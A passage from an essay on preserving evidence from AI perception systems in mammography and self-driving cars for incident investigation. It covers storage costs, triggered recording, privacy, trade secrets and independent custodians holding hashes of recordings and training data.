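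In breast screening, file size is a poor reason not to keep the images a network was given. A mammogram of 3,328 by 4,096 pixels at two bytes each takes 27 megabytes, so the usual four views take about 110. Hospitals already keep scans, but some store only a version processed for viewing. If the network's input was the raw image, rerunning the network on the processed version may give a different score.

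The manufacturer is legally responsible for monitoring its device, but according to the draft, much of the data comes from the places that use it. A contract or law may therefore need to require hospitals to share their patients' later diagnoses.

### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

The argument over event data recorders gives some idea of what the industry will say about sensor recording. In comments to NHTSA, a suppliers' association explained why recording even a few more kilobytes was expensive. The data sit in temporary memory, so the recorder needs enough reserve power to save them after the car's electrical system fails. That may require larger capacitors, a new circuit board, a different housing and possibly new crash tests. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that recording the extra data needed only minor software work and a little more memory.

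NHTSA expected the delay to save the industry $35.5 million to $89.8 million between 2027 and 2030. At 15 million new vehicles a year over four years, that is roughly $0.60 to $1.50 per vehicle. Recording eight cameras would cost much more. The objection is reasonable for cheap cars with basic driver assistance but weak for robotaxis, which already carry powerful computers and whose owners collect sensor data to train the next version.

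Triggered recording reduces the amount of data that must be stored. The car keeps a short rolling recording and saves it only when a trigger occurs. The choice of trigger is critical, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may also fail to register hitting one. Besides collisions, a sensible list would include hard braking, a call to a remote helper and a notice from the police, though a notice can arrive long after the car has overwritten the recording. Late detections should also be on the list. If a pedestrian first appears in the object list eight metres ahead on an open road, the system probably missed that person earlier, and the recording is worth saving even if nobody was hurt.

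Privacy is hard to protect because cameras film people who never agreed to it, and a recording can reveal where someone was and with whom. One anonymous commenter told NHTSA that longer recordings need strict limits on access by third parties. Blurring faces is the usual protection, but it alters the evidence and may change the network's score. For the few seconds needed to find the cause, it is better to leave the images unaltered and restrict who can see them.

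That compromise has long existed in aviation. American law bars the NTSB from publishing cockpit voice recordings, but its investigators listen to them and may release relevant parts of a transcript. The IEEE group proposed a similar arrangement for cars. Encrypted digital keys would protect the data from tampering but give access to the vehicle's owner and anyone else with a legal right to them. The group also worried that someone could plug into a car's diagnostic port after a crash and delete the record.

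Manufacturers also have a legitimate reason to keep their networks secret, since anyone with the weights could copy the product. But an investigator rarely needs a copy of the weights. The manufacturer could run the archived network on a sealed computer, while an independent expert chooses the images and receives every score. This is enough to test the effect of glare, a lower threshold or a different coat. Activation patching requires access to the network's internal activations, which a court can grant to a named expert under a confidentiality order.

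*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* separates what a developer should put in an incident report from the more sensitive material the developer should keep and give to investigators on request. This distinction would suit perception systems too. A public report can give the software version and describe the test, while the images and weights stay with people who have a duty to protect them.

None of these arrangements works if the manufacturer can lose the only copy. An independent custodian, such as a safety board or a bonded laboratory, could hold each release in encrypted form, which takes little storage because the files are small. Sensor recordings are larger, and sending 45 gigabytes at 50 megabits a second takes two hours. In the meantime, the car can send a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the recording that changes if anyone alters a single pixel. If the custodian later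 receives a file with the same hash, it can be confident that the file is the original recording. If the recording is deleted, the hash can't restore it but still proves that it existed, which took the plaintiffs in Miami years to establish.

Training data are the least suited to being held in full by a custodian. They can run to millions of images, and the manufacturer may license some of them from others or have to erase some at a patient's request. The custodian could instead hold the data's lineage, the random seeds and a hash of every example. After a failure, investigators could then at least tell which examples were missing and whether the data for retraining matched the data the network had learned from.
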